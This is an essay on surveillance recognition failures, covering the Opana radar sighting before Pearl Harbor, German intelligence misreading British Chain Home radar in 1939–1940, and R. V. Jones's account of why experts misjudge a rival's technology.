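# Failures of recognition in surveillance: seeing dangerous activity without grasping what it means

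## What it means to observe something and not recognise it

Surveillance is the sustained watching of people, places or signals to learn what another party is doing. The observer who conducts it may be a guard with a camera, an intelligence agency or a state. Surveillance can fail because the observer never sees what matters. It can also fail because nobody grasps the meaning of what the observer has seen, recorded and even passed on.

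A recognition failure occurs when an observer has evidence of a dangerous activity but misinterprets it or considers it harmless. The opposite error, false recognition, is mistaking a harmless activity for a dangerous one. Historians of intelligence describe recognition failures mostly in studies of surprise attack, while engineers and psychologists describe them in studies of accidents and expert judgement. Ignorance explains some of these failures, but it is harder to explain those of observers who knew more about the field than the people they were watching.

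### From collection to response

Several steps separate a dangerous activity from any action against it, and surveillance can fail at each one. Suppose a port authority keeps a camera on a quay, and one night a crew planning to build a bomb unloads drums of a chemical used in both fertiliser and explosives.

1. Collection is the gathering of information. It fails if the camera is off or points at the wrong quay.
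2. Detection is registering that something is there. The camera films the boat, but the guard is looking at another screen.
3. Identification is working out what the thing is. The guard sees the drums and takes them for diesel fuel.
4. Recognition of significance is working out why it matters. The guard reads the label, knows the chemical by name, and thinks of farmers.
5. Warning is telling someone who can act. The guard does think of a bomb, but leaves a note for the morning shift.
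6. Response is the action itself. The guard rings the police at once and no car comes.

The word "recognition", used alone, can mean either identifying something or grasping its significance. A guard who correctly identifies a chemical but associates it with farmers has still failed to recognise what is going on.

Warning is listed separately because it involves a separate decision. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision-analysis paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert a decision maker or wait to learn more. She revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios as signals come in, but her choice also depends on how fast the crisis is moving and what she believes the decision maker prefers, so she may understand the signals and still wait.

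Three terms from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that grew partly out of work on radar, help describe an observer's performance. A hit is a danger that the observer reports, a miss is a danger that the observer does not report, and a false alarm is a report of a danger that is not there. A miss can arise at any step up to and including the warning, so a count of misses gives little indication of how many were recognition failures.

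### The radar contact at Opana

On Sunday 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The US Army had a few mobile radar sets on the island, including one at Opana, near the northern tip. Two privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were due to run it from four until seven that morning. At seven the truck to breakfast had not arrived, so they kept the set on to give Elliott some practice.

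At 7:02 an echo appeared 136 miles away, so large that Lockard suspected a fault in the equipment. In the *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, given to the Army Pearl Harbor Board, a wartime inquiry, he recalled checking the equipment, finding nothing wrong, and deciding that he was looking at a flight of some sort, the largest group he had ever seen on the screen.

The contact nearly went unreported. According to the Joint Committee's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, which Congress took some four years after the attack, Elliott wanted to phone it in and Lockard saw no reason to, since their scheduled exercise had ended at seven. Elliott argued that an unscheduled plot would make a better interception exercise for the Army and Navy, not that the contact might be dangerous. Lockard gave way. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre at Fort Shafter because the plotters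 had gone to breakfast, so Elliott tried the ordinary line and reached a switchboard operator, who found the one officer still there.

This was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. He told the first official inquiry, in the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, that he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before and had very little idea of his duties. On his way to work in the small hours, he had heard a local radio station on the air. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that uninterrupted music on the radio guided bombers in from the mainland. Tyler therefore suspected that a flight of B-17s, four-engined American bombers, was on its way. The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site* confirms that B-17s were due that morning. When Lockard told him about a large number of aircraft, Tyler thought for a moment and told him not to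 worry about it.

The echo came from the first wave of the attack, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser puts at 183 aircraft. Lockard and Elliott kept plotting it until, about 20 miles out, they lost it among echoes from the mountains. They took the log back to camp because they wanted to show off the distance at which they had detected it. The log held the times, distances and bearings of the approaching raid, from which any competent reader could have redrawn its course. Tyler misread the same attack a second time a few minutes before eight, when he heard a noise, stepped outside, and took the planes he saw over Pearl Harbor for Navy bombers practising.

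Collection, detection and most of the reporting had worked. Identification was partly right, since everyone involved understood that these were aircraft, and many of them, but nobody worked out whose they were. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Oahu had no fixed approach lanes to distinguish friendly flights from hostile ones, so Tyler had to guess. It also reports that the fighters were on four-hour alert. A correct guess at about 7:20 would have gained roughly half an hour, which was too little for those fighters, though ships' gun crews might have used it, so the failure to recognise the aircraft as hostile accounts for only part of the damage.

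### A working test

After many disasters, people say that the signs were all there. A case is a recognition failure if the observer had evidence at the time that would have supported the right interpretation, had they considered that interpretation.

Opana meets the test, which requires only that the evidence should have counted in favour of the right reading, not that it proved an attack. Tyler had a report of an unusually large formation, far out over the ocean and closing on the island, and a formation of that size fitted a raid better than it fitted a dozen or so B-17s. He agreed before the Roberts Commission that he would have alerted others if he had thought the planes hostile. Lockard told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that when the two privates reached camp and heard that Japan had attacked, they connected the news with their echo almost immediately. They had learned nothing new about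 the echo itself, but now had a hypothesis that explained it.

The same question separates recognition failure from three other problems that can look like it. The first is missing data. Northridge writes in *Pearl Harbor*, an essay that the CIA released in 1993, that the American defence establishment had no suspicion that a Japanese fleet was near Hawaii. Until 7:02 the Opana crew had no echo to misread. The second is successful concealment, in which the other side causes the data to be missing, as the Japanese fleet did by keeping its radios silent. A false cover story is harder to classify because it leaves the activity in plain view and supplies an innocent meaning for it. The third is a correct warning that leaders ignore. If Tyler had rung his superiors to say that enemy bombers were coming and they had done nothing, the failure would have been one of response, because someone would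 have recognised the attack.

The test is weak on the word "observer", because the answer can change depending on whose evidence is considered. Lockard knew nothing of an imminent war, and nobody had told him to look out for hostile aircraft. He was not, as his questioner put it, "in the know", though other people in the Army were. The Army as a whole had a good deal of evidence that pointed towards war, plus a large unexplained echo, while Tyler himself had the echo and a song on the radio. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say first whose evidence is in question and keep to that choice.

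### Signals, surprises and levels of awareness

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) gave the study of surprise attack its best-known terms, signal and noise. She was a historian at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) recounts that later readers used the book to analyse the Cuban missile crisis and the terrorist attacks of 2001. A signal, in her sense, is a piece of evidence that points to the particular danger. Noise is everything else that comes in, including evidence that points convincingly somewhere else. In 1941 some signs pointed to a Japanese advance to the south, and others to a move into Siberia. The pieces that pointed to Hawaii were scattered among several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of them and secrecy rules kept others from the people who needed them, so the main failure was in collation, the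 putting together of pieces from different sources.

This describes Washington better than Opana. Lockard remembered a dull morning with hardly any other traffic on the screen, so there was almost no noise to hide the echo. Tyler's board at Fort Shafter did carry other plots, which he said looked like the usual thing, so his situation was a little closer to Washington's. But the main trouble was what the men expected. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called this "a poverty of expectations" and considered it a greater danger than a lack of skill in reading signals.

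Zvi Lanir, an Israeli analyst who wrote about his country's surprise in the October 1973 war, distinguished situational from fundamental surprise. In a situational surprise, the event comes at a time or place the observer did not expect but fits their general picture of the world. In a fundamental surprise, the event shows that this picture was false. Lanir illustrated the difference with an anecdote about Webster, the dictionary-maker, who comes home to find his wife in the arms of a servant. She is surprised, while he is astonished. She had misjudged only when he would return, and could have avoided the surprise by locking the door, whereas he had misjudged his marriage.

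Woods, Dekker and colleagues, who write on error in complex systems, point out that Webster's discovery revealed only a small part of a larger problem. They also write that people often belittle information that contradicts their picture of the world, or ignore its diagnostic value. In one of their examples, people noticed a fire overseas but regarded it as irrelevant until they had a fire of their own, when it suddenly became critically important information.

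By this distinction, Opana was a situational surprise. The Army had put radar on Oahu to warn of aircraft, so it had already considered a hostile raid possible, and Tyler needed no new concept to think of one. Fairly modest measures, such as a briefing or a schedule of expected flights, can remedy a situational surprise. A schedule does not help an observer who has no concept of the event, because that observer does not know what to ask for.

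Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on pilots, divided situation awareness, an individual's grasp of what is going on around them, into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. At Opana, perception was good, as the crew had the aircraft's distance and bearing and some idea of the size of the group. Tyler failed at comprehension when he took the aircraft for friendly bombers, and he therefore wrongly expected them to come in and land. A recognition failure is a failure of comprehension. It often leads to a wrong forecast, though people can also understand a situation correctly and misjudge what comes next.

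### Hindsight

Everyone who reads about Opana knows how the morning ended, and this knowledge distorts judgement of what Tyler should have seen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiment in 1975. In the design that *Hindsight bias* describes, students read an account of an unfamiliar conflict, the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four groups were first told that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, and a fifth group was told nothing. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the paper, reports that people who had heard an outcome judged it more likely, whether or not it was the true one. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, and they were largely unaware of having done so. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer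 as they, or others, would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect persisted.

Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them published in 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a clear effect, with people giving the actual outcome a mean probability of about 61% under hindsight instructions and about 50% under foresight instructions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew the outcome, yet still misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to it. The bias in memory therefore seems more robust than the feeling that the outcome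 was obvious all along, and neither has a fixed size that one could subtract to correct for it.

The memory effect is the more troublesome of the two for historical cases because so much of the evidence is testimony. When the Joint Committee asked Elliott whether Lockard had mentioned B-17s after the phone call, he said he could not tell whether he had heard it that morning or picked it up from later publicity. Tyler spoke within weeks of the attack, but by then he had good reason to want his guess to sound sensible. The radar log is better evidence than either man's memory because the operators wrote it before they knew about the attack. Fischhoff's point about relevance also applies to Wohlstetter's vocabulary. The echo is easy to call a signal now, but that morning it was one more item that needed an explanation.

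### Observers who are ahead and observers who are behind

An understanding advantage means knowing more than the other party about a field as a whole. Someone with this advantage may still not recognise the particular thing they are looking at, just as a professor of chemistry may never have come across a particular compound. A capability gap is the difference between what two parties can do. The party that understands more can usually do more, but not always. A retired weapons designer watching a foreign arms plant through binoculars may understand it better than most of the people who work there, yet be unable to build anything himself.

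An observer may be more or less technically capable than the people he is watching. A less capable observer may lack the ideas he needs to understand what they are doing, like someone who has never heard of radio looking at an aerial. A more capable observer has those ideas and often has better instruments too, so ignorance of the field is a poor explanation for his mistakes.

Opana does not help much in showing how a technical advantage affects recognition. Tyler was a professional pilot and what he failed to recognise was a group of aircraft, so the failure can be explained without a technical gap in either direction. Northridge does blame national stereotypes and wishful thinking for some of the wider American misjudgement in 1941, and an observer's belief that he is ahead can do harm whether or not it is true. But studying the effect of a real advantage requires an observer whose command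 of the field is beyond doubt, such as the German radio engineers who failed to identify British radar in 1939 even though their own country had working radar sets.

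## How German intelligence misread British radar, 1939–1940

Britain and Germany each developed radar in secret in the 1930s, and both had working sets when war began in September 1939. The British network, Chain Home, had conspicuous towers that rose more than 300 feet above the coast facing Germany. The Luftwaffe, the German air force, marked the towers on its maps and sent an airship to listen for their signals, but it did not establish what they were until the summer of 1940. Even then, it misjudged how the British were using the information from radar.

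### How pulse radar works

A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and then listens. If the waves strike an aircraft, a tiny part of them comes back as an echo. Radio waves cover about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so the delay gives the distance:

range = speed of the waves × delay ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the waves travel to the aircraft and back. If an echo arrives after a thousandth of a second, the waves have travelled 300 km, so the aircraft is 150 km away.

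The transmitter has to leave a gap between pulses, or a late echo from one pulse will look like an early echo from the next. At 500 pulses a second, the gap is long enough for echoes to return from up to 300 km away, compared with 6,000 km at 25 pulses a second.

The set also has to find the aircraft's direction. It can send out a narrow beam and turn it like a searchlight, as the German early-warning radar Freya did. Or it can flood the whole area with radio waves and compare the strength of the echo at several receiving aerials, as Chain Home did.

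| | Chain Home | Freya |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | usually about 12 m (the sets covered 20–55 MHz) | roughly 1.2 to 2.5 m, depending on the version and the account |
| Pulses per second | 25 | 500 |
| Length of a pulse | 6 to 25 millionths of a second | 2 to 3 millionths of a second |
| Transmission | fixed flood about 150 degrees wide | narrow beam from a rotating aerial |
| Height of aircraft | measured, with some effort | not measured accurately |
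| Stations working in September 1939 | 21 | 8 |

The Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Newsletter 2017 Spring* (2017) calls Chain Home technically primitive, which is fair. Robert Watson-Watt, the radio physicist who led the project, wanted a network quickly and used commercial parts wherever he could. His assistant Arnold Wilkins first proposed a wavelength of 50 metres, because a bomber with a 25-metre wingspan would reflect such waves much as an aerial of the right length would. Broadcasters were crowding into that band, so the team moved to shorter waves in steps and found they worked just as well. Even 12-metre waves need large aerials, which is why the towers were so tall. The Radar Museum's *The Birth of Radar and the Second World War* gives heights of 360 feet for the steel transmitter towers and 240 feet for the receiver towers, which the builders made of timber to reduce stray reflections.

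The pulses were slow partly because waves of this length can bounce off the upper atmosphere, hit the ground thousands of kilometres away and return. The operators needed a long gap between pulses to keep those echoes off the screen. Neighbouring stations also had to avoid transmitting at the same moment, so they kept time by the mains electricity supply, which alternated 50 times a second across the country. Each station sent one pulse for every two cycles.

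### What a German engineer would have expected

An engineer who knew Germany's Freya radar would have listened for a much shorter wavelength than Chain Home's, hundreds of pulses a second, and a signal that swelled and faded as the beam swept past. Chain Home's transmission did not sweep. It was mostly at the upper end of the short-wave band, where long-distance radio traffic was normal, and it came from masts that looked like those of a broadcasting station. In headphones, Freya's 500 pulses a second make a steady note, while Chain Home's 25 make a rattle in step with the mains, which suggests faulty electrical equipment. Pulses at long wavelengths also had a respectable scientific explanation, because Watson-Watt's group had published reports on the upper atmosphere as cover for its early experiments.

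Still, the signals were some evidence of radar, because a radio station that sends messages has to vary its signal, and Chain Home repeated the same pulse all day. Anyone who had traced the pulses to a line of coastal towers and considered their purpose would have ranked measuring distance among the most likely explanations.

### The towers and General Martini

The first masts went up at Orfordness in Suffolk. An unsigned account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare reports that German air force maps labelled them as a radio-transmitting station. Others followed at nearby Bawdsey and in Kent and Essex, and by early 1939 masts stood or were going up from the Isle of Wight to Orkney. The US Department of Defense's *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a short article for signals-intelligence staff, says German intelligence mostly dismissed them as part of a new communications system.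 In one version, the Germans concluded that the masts were for long-range naval communication, which would explain why they were on the coast.

General Wolfgang Martini, who headed the Luftwaffe's signals service, had been a radio enthusiast since his schooldays. He became radar's main champion in the high command after watching a demonstration of the German naval version in November 1938. He suspected that the British were also developing radar, possibly at different wavelengths. So at least one senior German officer had the right hypothesis before the war began, and had even allowed for the difference in wavelength that would cause the most trouble.

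To test it, he asked for an airship, because an aeroplane was too small for the equipment and could not stay in one place long enough to record a series of signals. Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, agreed.

### The airship flights

In the usual story, the airship left Frankfurt one night in May 1939 with Martini on board and receiving aerials slung below the gondola. Off Bawdsey it turned north and followed the coast. According to Weapons and Warfare, every receiver picked up only a loud crackling. The radar operators at Bawdsey and Canewdon were watching the largest echo they had ever seen. When the airship radioed home a position a few miles off Yorkshire, the British plot showed it over Hull, well inland. Air Marshal Pretty, then a junior officer on duty at Fighter Command, recalled that they were tempted to send the crew a correction but kept quiet because it would have given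 the radar away.

A second flight began on 2 August. Martini stayed behind. His deputy, Lieutenant Colonel Gosewisch, had orders to keep about 15 miles offshore and record the wavelength, strength and direction of every high-frequency signal. The airship went as far north as Scapa Flow, the naval base in Orkney, but returned with nothing useful. Two British aircraft met it off the Scottish coast, and newspapers reported it. Berlin replied that recent storms might have blown the airship off course.

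Accounts disagree about which airship this was, partly because Germany had two named Graf Zeppelin. The US Department of Defense article and Ridley's *Generalleutnant Wolfgang Martini's 3rd Abteilung* both name the older one, LZ 127, but it had retired in June 1937. LZ 130 first flew in September 1938 and spent much of 1939 on listening flights, and its captain, Albert Sammt, included the August trip in his memoirs. Made in Perth's *German Air Reconnaissance* dates that trip to 2–4 August and reports that it lasted over 48 hours and covered 2,612 miles, the longest LZ 130 had made. *The Cruise of Zeppelin LZ130 2nd Aug 1939*, a thread on a pilots' forum, cites a press cutting of 4 August about the interception. Both LZ 130 and the dates are therefore well supported for the August flight.

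The evidence for the May flight is much weaker. Ridley dates it to 17 May, Weapons and Warfare to the end of the month, and another account to 30 May. *the last zeppelin raid 1939*, a thread on an aviation forum, lists secret flights by LZ 130 in April, June and July but none in May. Some of the May story may describe the August flight instead. Weapons and Warfare says British radar tracked the airship in May and missed it in August. But Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system*, part of an oral-history project on radar, describes stations tracking it on 3 August, when the echo looked like 50 to 100 aircraft approaching at only 60 mph. The crackling also calls for some caution, because it comes from the May story.

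### Why the listeners found nothing

There are at least four explanations, and they do not all describe a failure of recognition.

According to the Bournemouth University account, German operators received the transmissions but could not tell them from interference, and may have suspected that they came from the British electricity grid. The account names no German who said this, but the idea is physically plausible because Chain Home synchronized its pulses with the mains.

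After the war, Martini gave another reason to the British radar pioneer Edward Fennessy, according to the blog wwdeux. German naval radar used much shorter wavelengths, so the scientists on board concluded that the signals they were receiving had nothing to do with detection equipment. Ridley agrees that they heard something at ten to thirteen metres, but later in the same article he says Martini listened on the wrong wavelengths and picked up nothing. WW2Today's *Enemy Sighted* also says they monitored the wrong frequency. This was a failure of recognition only if the Germans heard the pulses and dismissed them. If they tuned their receivers elsewhere, they failed to collect the signals, though the same assumption about wavelength may have caused either mistake.

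Ernst Breuning, who wrote the chapter on these flights in Sammt's memoirs, blamed Martini. He wrote that Martini was sending out strong pulses across a broad band to find which wavelengths carried best that day, and that these swamped the airship's receivers at the 10 to 12 metres the British were using. Breuning said he repeatedly asked him to stop, without success. If so, the listeners would have had little chance of detecting the British signals. But Breuning is a doubtful witness. He remembered Spitfires circling the airship, whereas press reports at the time named a Miles Magister, a small trainer, and an Avro Anson. He also described a British delegation searching the airship at Frankfurt after a diplomatic protest, but there is no official record of that protest. Both he and Martini had reason to blame someone else.

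Weapons and Warfare blames the equipment. After the first flight, the technicians attributed the noise to a fault in the installation and reflections from the airship's envelope, and more faults developed in August. The thread *the last zeppelin raid 1939* agrees that the structure of LZ 130 disturbed its receivers, but says the crew solved the problem by lowering directional aerials in a basket up to 1,200 metres below the hull. It dates this solution to before the flights of spring 1939. If so, interference from the hull is a poor explanation for the problems in August.

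A fifth story, which Churchill told in his memoirs and Made in Perth repeats, is that the British had switched their radar off. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of stations tracking the airship.

None of these witnesses can settle the matter, but evidence from the ground a year later helps. During the campaign in France in May and June 1940, German listeners picked up pulses at 12 metres and could not work out their source or purpose. They had no airship hull to contend with, and they were plainly listening on the right wavelength. According to The History Man at Large (2011), a history blog, a scientist at Luftwaffe headquarters recognised the signals as radar only in early July. The blog is unreliable on some of the technical background, since it traces German radar largely to captured French sets even though Freya was already being tested in 1938, but its date is close to those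 in other accounts.

So German specialists did have the signals for a time without recognising them, whatever happened on the airship. The working test used for Opana is whether the evidence would have supported the right interpretation. By that test, France in 1940 is the safer example of a recognition failure, and the August flight is only a probable one. Martini's experience also shows that a correct hypothesis may not be enough. According to Ridley, he decided that the stations had not been operating during his flights and went on believing in a British radar chain, but he had nothing to convince the sceptics. If Martini's account to Fennessy is accurate, the scientists on board had judged British radar by their own sets, a habit of experts that R. V. Jones, wartime head of scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, later wrote about.

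### Identification without understanding

After France fell, the Germans could listen to British radar signals from the French coast. In mid-June 1940 the German aeronautical research institute set up a special group under Professor von Handel, which traced the pulses to installations on the English side of the Channel. Martini's specialists also studied a British set that the retreating army had abandoned in Normandy. It was a poor gun-laying radar, used to aim anti-aircraft guns. It gave them a low opinion of British radar in general, although it had little to do with a national warning network.

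By 10 July, the British date for the start of the Battle of Britain, the institute had warned Luftwaffe units that they could not expect to approach undetected, even in cloud. The Germans had now identified Chain Home but still did not recognise its significance, for a reason that came from their own experience.

On 18 December 1939, Freya sets detected 22 British bombers 113 km away, heading for Wilhelmshaven. German fighters shot down many of them, but reached them only after they had made their run over the harbour. The Germans found it harder to get the radar information to the pilots in a usable form than to detect the aircraft. They assumed that the British had the same difficulty and would therefore gain little from radar.

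The British had the same difficulty and had discovered it earlier. In a trial at Bawdsey in 1937, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, watched the controllers struggle to direct their fighters while he could hear the bombers passing overhead. The pilots were receiving too many reports, many of them contradictory. Dowding concluded that the reporting was the problem, and the network that grew out of this conclusion is now known as the Dowding system.

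In outline, a Chain Home radar operator read off the range and bearing of an echo and estimated the height and number of aircraft. Plotters converted these figures into a map position and telephoned it to a central filter room at Bentley Priory, near London. Chain Home's bearings could be out by as much as 12 degrees, so two stations often reported the same raid at positions miles apart. The filter room's staff combined the reports they judged to be of the same raid into a single numbered track and labelled it hostile or friendly. They then telephoned the tracks to the headquarters of the regional groups and to the sector stations, the airfields from which controllers directed the fighters by radio. Chain Home could not detect aircraft behind its stations, so the Observer Corps followed raids by eye and ear once they had crossed the coast.

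An engineer across the Channel could measure Chain Home's wavelength and pulse rate and correctly conclude that it was a cruder radar than Freya. But the filter room, which made up for much of that crudeness, sent out no radio pulses for him to measure.

### Study Blue and the assessments of 1940

Most Luftwaffe planning against Britain rested on Study Blue, a survey that Göring ordered and that Colonel Josef "Beppo" Schmid's intelligence department compiled between January and June 1939. Civilian specialists in industry, trade and politics helped Schmid, and the group met once or twice a week. The study seems to have been most reliable about things its compilers could find on a map. The History Man at Large rates its information on aircraft factories and RAF bases as excellent, but *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* quotes a description of the 94-page study as "a mixture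 of truth and falsehood".

They did much worse with the defences. In a report of 2 May 1939, Schmid wrote that Britain could protect little more than the London area. Cox, who was head of the RAF's Air Historical Branch, suggests in *A Comparative Analysis of RAF and Luftwaffe Intelligence* that Schmid did not know about British radar and so assumed that the RAF would have to keep fighters on patrol. His inference is convincing. A defender without early warning has to keep aircraft up all day in case a raid comes, and no country has enough aircraft for that. If Schmid did reason this way, his arithmetic may have been sound, but his false assumption led him to badly underestimate the defences.

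The next major assessment from Schmid's department is dated 16 July 1940, after the institute's group had traced the pulses. It credited the RAF with 900 fighters, about 675 of them serviceable, when Fighter Command had 622 serviceable. It counted 3,200 searchlights and 2,308 anti-aircraft guns and explained why wind limited the use of barrage balloons, but it did not mention radar. WW2Today's *The Role Of Intelligence In The Battle Of Britain* considers this perhaps the worst error in the document. Cox suggests that either Martini's service had not told Schmid's department about radar because of the rivalry between them, or nobody in the department had the technical knowledge to see why it mattered.

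Three weeks later Schmid did have relevant evidence. Martini's monitors had overheard ground controllers directing British fighters by radio and had established that the controllers were using radar information. In a circular to the Luftwaffe's operational commands on 8 August, Schmid reasoned that because the fighters took their orders from the ground, they must be tied to their own ground stations, so the RAF could not quickly assemble a strong force at any one point. He concluded that a massed attack would meet only light opposition.

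Schmid's conclusion was almost the opposite of the truth. Radar could detect large formations more easily as they gathered over the continent, and the earlier detection gave controllers more time to bring squadrons together. As Cox points out, the monitors should also have noticed squadrons moving between sectors and fighting some distance from their bases. Schmid had already described the RAF's command as inflexible in July, and when he learned about ground control, he took it as confirmation.

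### The attacks on the radar stations

Between 12 and 18 August 1940, the Luftwaffe bombed several Chain Home stations, attacking Ventnor on the Isle of Wight more than once. A lucky hit on the power supply put part of the chain in Kent out of action, but the Luftwaffe largely stopped attacking the stations after that week.

There were two main reasons, and both were wrong inferences from correct observations. Pilots correctly reported that the masts were still standing after the bombing, since blast passes straight through an open steel lattice. The Germans concluded that the vital equipment must be in bombproof bunkers, but some of it was in wooden huts. Martini's listeners could still hear the stations transmitting and concluded that they were working, but the British were deliberately transmitting from damaged stations that could no longer receive echoes. Such a radar is useless, but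 from a distance it sounds the same as a working one. The trick depended on the Germans having identified the signals, since a listener who took the pulses for interference would not have cared whether they continued.

British fighters also learned to expect the attacks, and the dive-bombers suffered such heavy losses that the Luftwaffe withdrew them from the battle. Even so, Cox believes that the bombing had put several stations out of action and that the defensive system "would have been crippled" if the attacks had continued.

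### Was Germany really ahead?

The case is interesting mainly because the Germans seem to have understood radar better than the British they were observing. In the design of radar sets, they mostly did. Germany's Freya used shorter waves, produced a sharper picture, and did with one movable aerial what Britain's Chain Home needed a field of towers to do. Chain Home was better at measuring height, and there was far more of it. Murray, in *German and British Adaptations and the Context of German Strategic Decision*, describes German technological and scientific advantages in the battle generally, but finds that the Germans adapted less well than the British. According to the US Department of Defense article, however, Martini finally learned from his listening posts in France that the British were ahead.

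The disagreement largely disappears if building radar is treated separately from using it. German engineers led in building it, while the RAF was far ahead in using it. Ridley adds that the Luftwaffe saw radar as a matter for defence, and so mainly for the army, and had given little thought to how an enemy might use it. Poland and France had made no significant use of radar, so the Luftwaffe had had no chance to learn from them.

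In France, and probably on the airship, specialists with a technical lead failed to identify the signals because they misread a cruder version of something they had built themselves. Schmid's mistake in his circular is closer to that of an observer who is technically behind. He was an intelligence officer, not a radio engineer, and he was judging a system of fighter control more advanced than anything his own side had.

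### How much difference it made

Weapons and Warfare seems to overstate the importance of the airship's faulty equipment. It argues that if the equipment had worked properly, the Luftwaffe would have studied radar seriously, jammed it and kept bombing it, which might have changed the Battle of Britain. But the Luftwaffe had identified Chain Home by July 1940 and still treated it as a minor matter, so the same commanders might not have cared more in 1939.

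Jamming is the best argument that the delay hurt the Germans. They began jamming from France in July 1940, but British operators soon learned to deal with it, and the Germans did not have more sophisticated equipment ready until September. With an extra year, they might have had it in place when the main offensive began in mid-August.

Misjudging the control system probably did the Germans more harm. According to Cox, Fighter Command came closest to defeat in the last week of August and the first week of September, when the Luftwaffe concentrated on the sector airfields of south-east England and damaged six out of seven. These attacks hit the Dowding system where it was weakest, because the telephone links to and from the airfields' operations rooms were particularly vulnerable. Cox thinks the Germans may have picked out these airfields by taking bearings on the controllers' radio traffic,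 but they do not appear to have understood how much Fighter Command depended on them. On 7 September they switched their main effort to London, partly because some commanders believed Fighter Command was already finished.

That belief came from claims of aircraft shot down, which were three to four times the real figure and had nothing to do with radar. The Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020) likewise lists poor knowledge of British radar among several German intelligence failures, including a lack of information on suitable targets and a habit of underestimating the RAF. It is therefore impossible to say how the battle would have gone if the Germans had understood British radar but still made their other mistakes.

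The size of an intelligence error is evidently a poor guide to the damage it does. In June 1940 British air intelligence made its own mistake, estimating that the Luftwaffe had 5,000 front-line aircraft when it had about 2,000. Cox finds that this did little harm, because it only encouraged Dowding to conserve his fighters, which he was already doing.

### Klein Heidelberg

The Germans eventually understood Chain Home's signals well enough to use them. Griffiths and Willis describe Klein Heidelberg, a system that strengthened German air defences by using the British transmissions. It had receivers on the coast of occupied Europe but no transmitter of its own. gyges.dk's *The Klein Heidelberg*, which draws mainly on a British intelligence report of November 1944, lists one station in the Netherlands, one in Belgium and four in France. The first station began operating in August 1943 and the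 others by the end of that year.

Each receiver picked up a Chain Home pulse twice, once directly from England and once as an echo from an aircraft. Suppose the receiver was 50 km from the transmitter and the echo arrived 0.5 milliseconds after the direct pulse. Radio waves travel 150 km in that time, so the path from transmitter to aircraft to receiver was 50 + 150 = 200 km long. The aircraft was therefore somewhere on an ellipse with the transmitter at one focus and the receiver at the other, and the direction of the echo showed where on the ellipse it was. If the echo came in at right angles to the line between the two stations, the aircraft was about 94 km from the receiver.

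Chain Home suited this purpose because its pulses constantly reached every aircraft in front of it, rather than sweeping, so the Germans did not need to know which way a British beam was pointing. Klein Heidelberg sent out nothing that the Allies could detect, and they did not learn of it until 1944, when most of its stations had been working for less than a year.

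## Why an observer who is ahead can misread a rival

British scientists also misjudged German equipment, for reasons similar to those that had misled German engineers about Chain Home. R. V. Jones of the Air Ministry, who had to deal with the results, described them in a lecture to the Royal United Service Institution in February 1947. In the printed version, *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), he said that Britain's experts were repeatedly wrong about new German weapons, although they were more often than not better in their own fields than their German counterparts. He thought their errors must have some common factor.

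### The expert as a source

Jones's explanation starts from the division of intelligence work into collection and collation. Collectors gather information by source, such as photographs, intercepted messages or prisoners' statements, and collators reorganize it by subject to show what the enemy is doing. The usual practice was to ask the leading British authority on a subject to interpret the reports about it. Jones thought the expert should instead be treated as another source. A radio scientist knows what radio waves can and cannot do, so he is in effect an agent who spies on the laws of nature. His knowledge is valuable because those laws are the same in every country, but he can be mistaken, like any other source. If he contradicts the photographs and the prisoners, the collator should re-examine all the evidence, including the expert's, before deciding.

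In *The Scientific Intelligencer* (1956), Jones gives the example of the radar stations that guided German night fighters in 1942. Aerial photographs showed two 25-foot dish aerials at each station, one always with three searchlights around it and the other with none. Jones's section inferred that the dish with searchlights followed the British bomber, which the Germans wanted to light up, and that the other followed the German fighter, which they did not want to light up.

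British radar experts doubted that the Germans were using two separate radars to bring two aircraft together. In British practice, a second dish would be a spare, and the experts knew from experience how hard it was to guide aircraft this way. If one set watches both aircraft, an error in the set shifts both positions by the same amount and does no harm. With two sets, each has to be accurate in its own right. The experts were correct about all of this, but they judged what the Germans were doing by what a sensible engineer would do. The Germans had made their radar accurate enough to use two sets.

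Jones also tried to explain why experts could be so emphatic when they were wrong. Physics has made great advances by accepting that certain things are impossible, such as sending a signal faster than light. Jones called such rules "principles of impotence" and thought they tempted people whose experiments failed to decide that nature forbids the result, and then to discourage colleagues from trying. British service laboratories had spent eighteen years looking for materials that would detect infra-red light at longer wavelengths. They had tried lead sulphide, among others, and got no further than about 1.8 microns. By 1944 the Germans had lead sulphide cells that worked at 3.5 microns. The Germans likewise believed that radio valves could not generate centimetre waves, until they recovered a British radar set that used such waves.

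Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the war, made a similar point about invention. He put part of the American lag in jet aircraft down to developers "who knew too much about the subject", in a passage quoted in SKMurphy's *Vannevar Bush on Modern Arms and Free Men* (2024). Because Bush was not writing about intelligence, his remark supports Jones's account of the habit more than Jones's account of how it affects people reading reports about an enemy.

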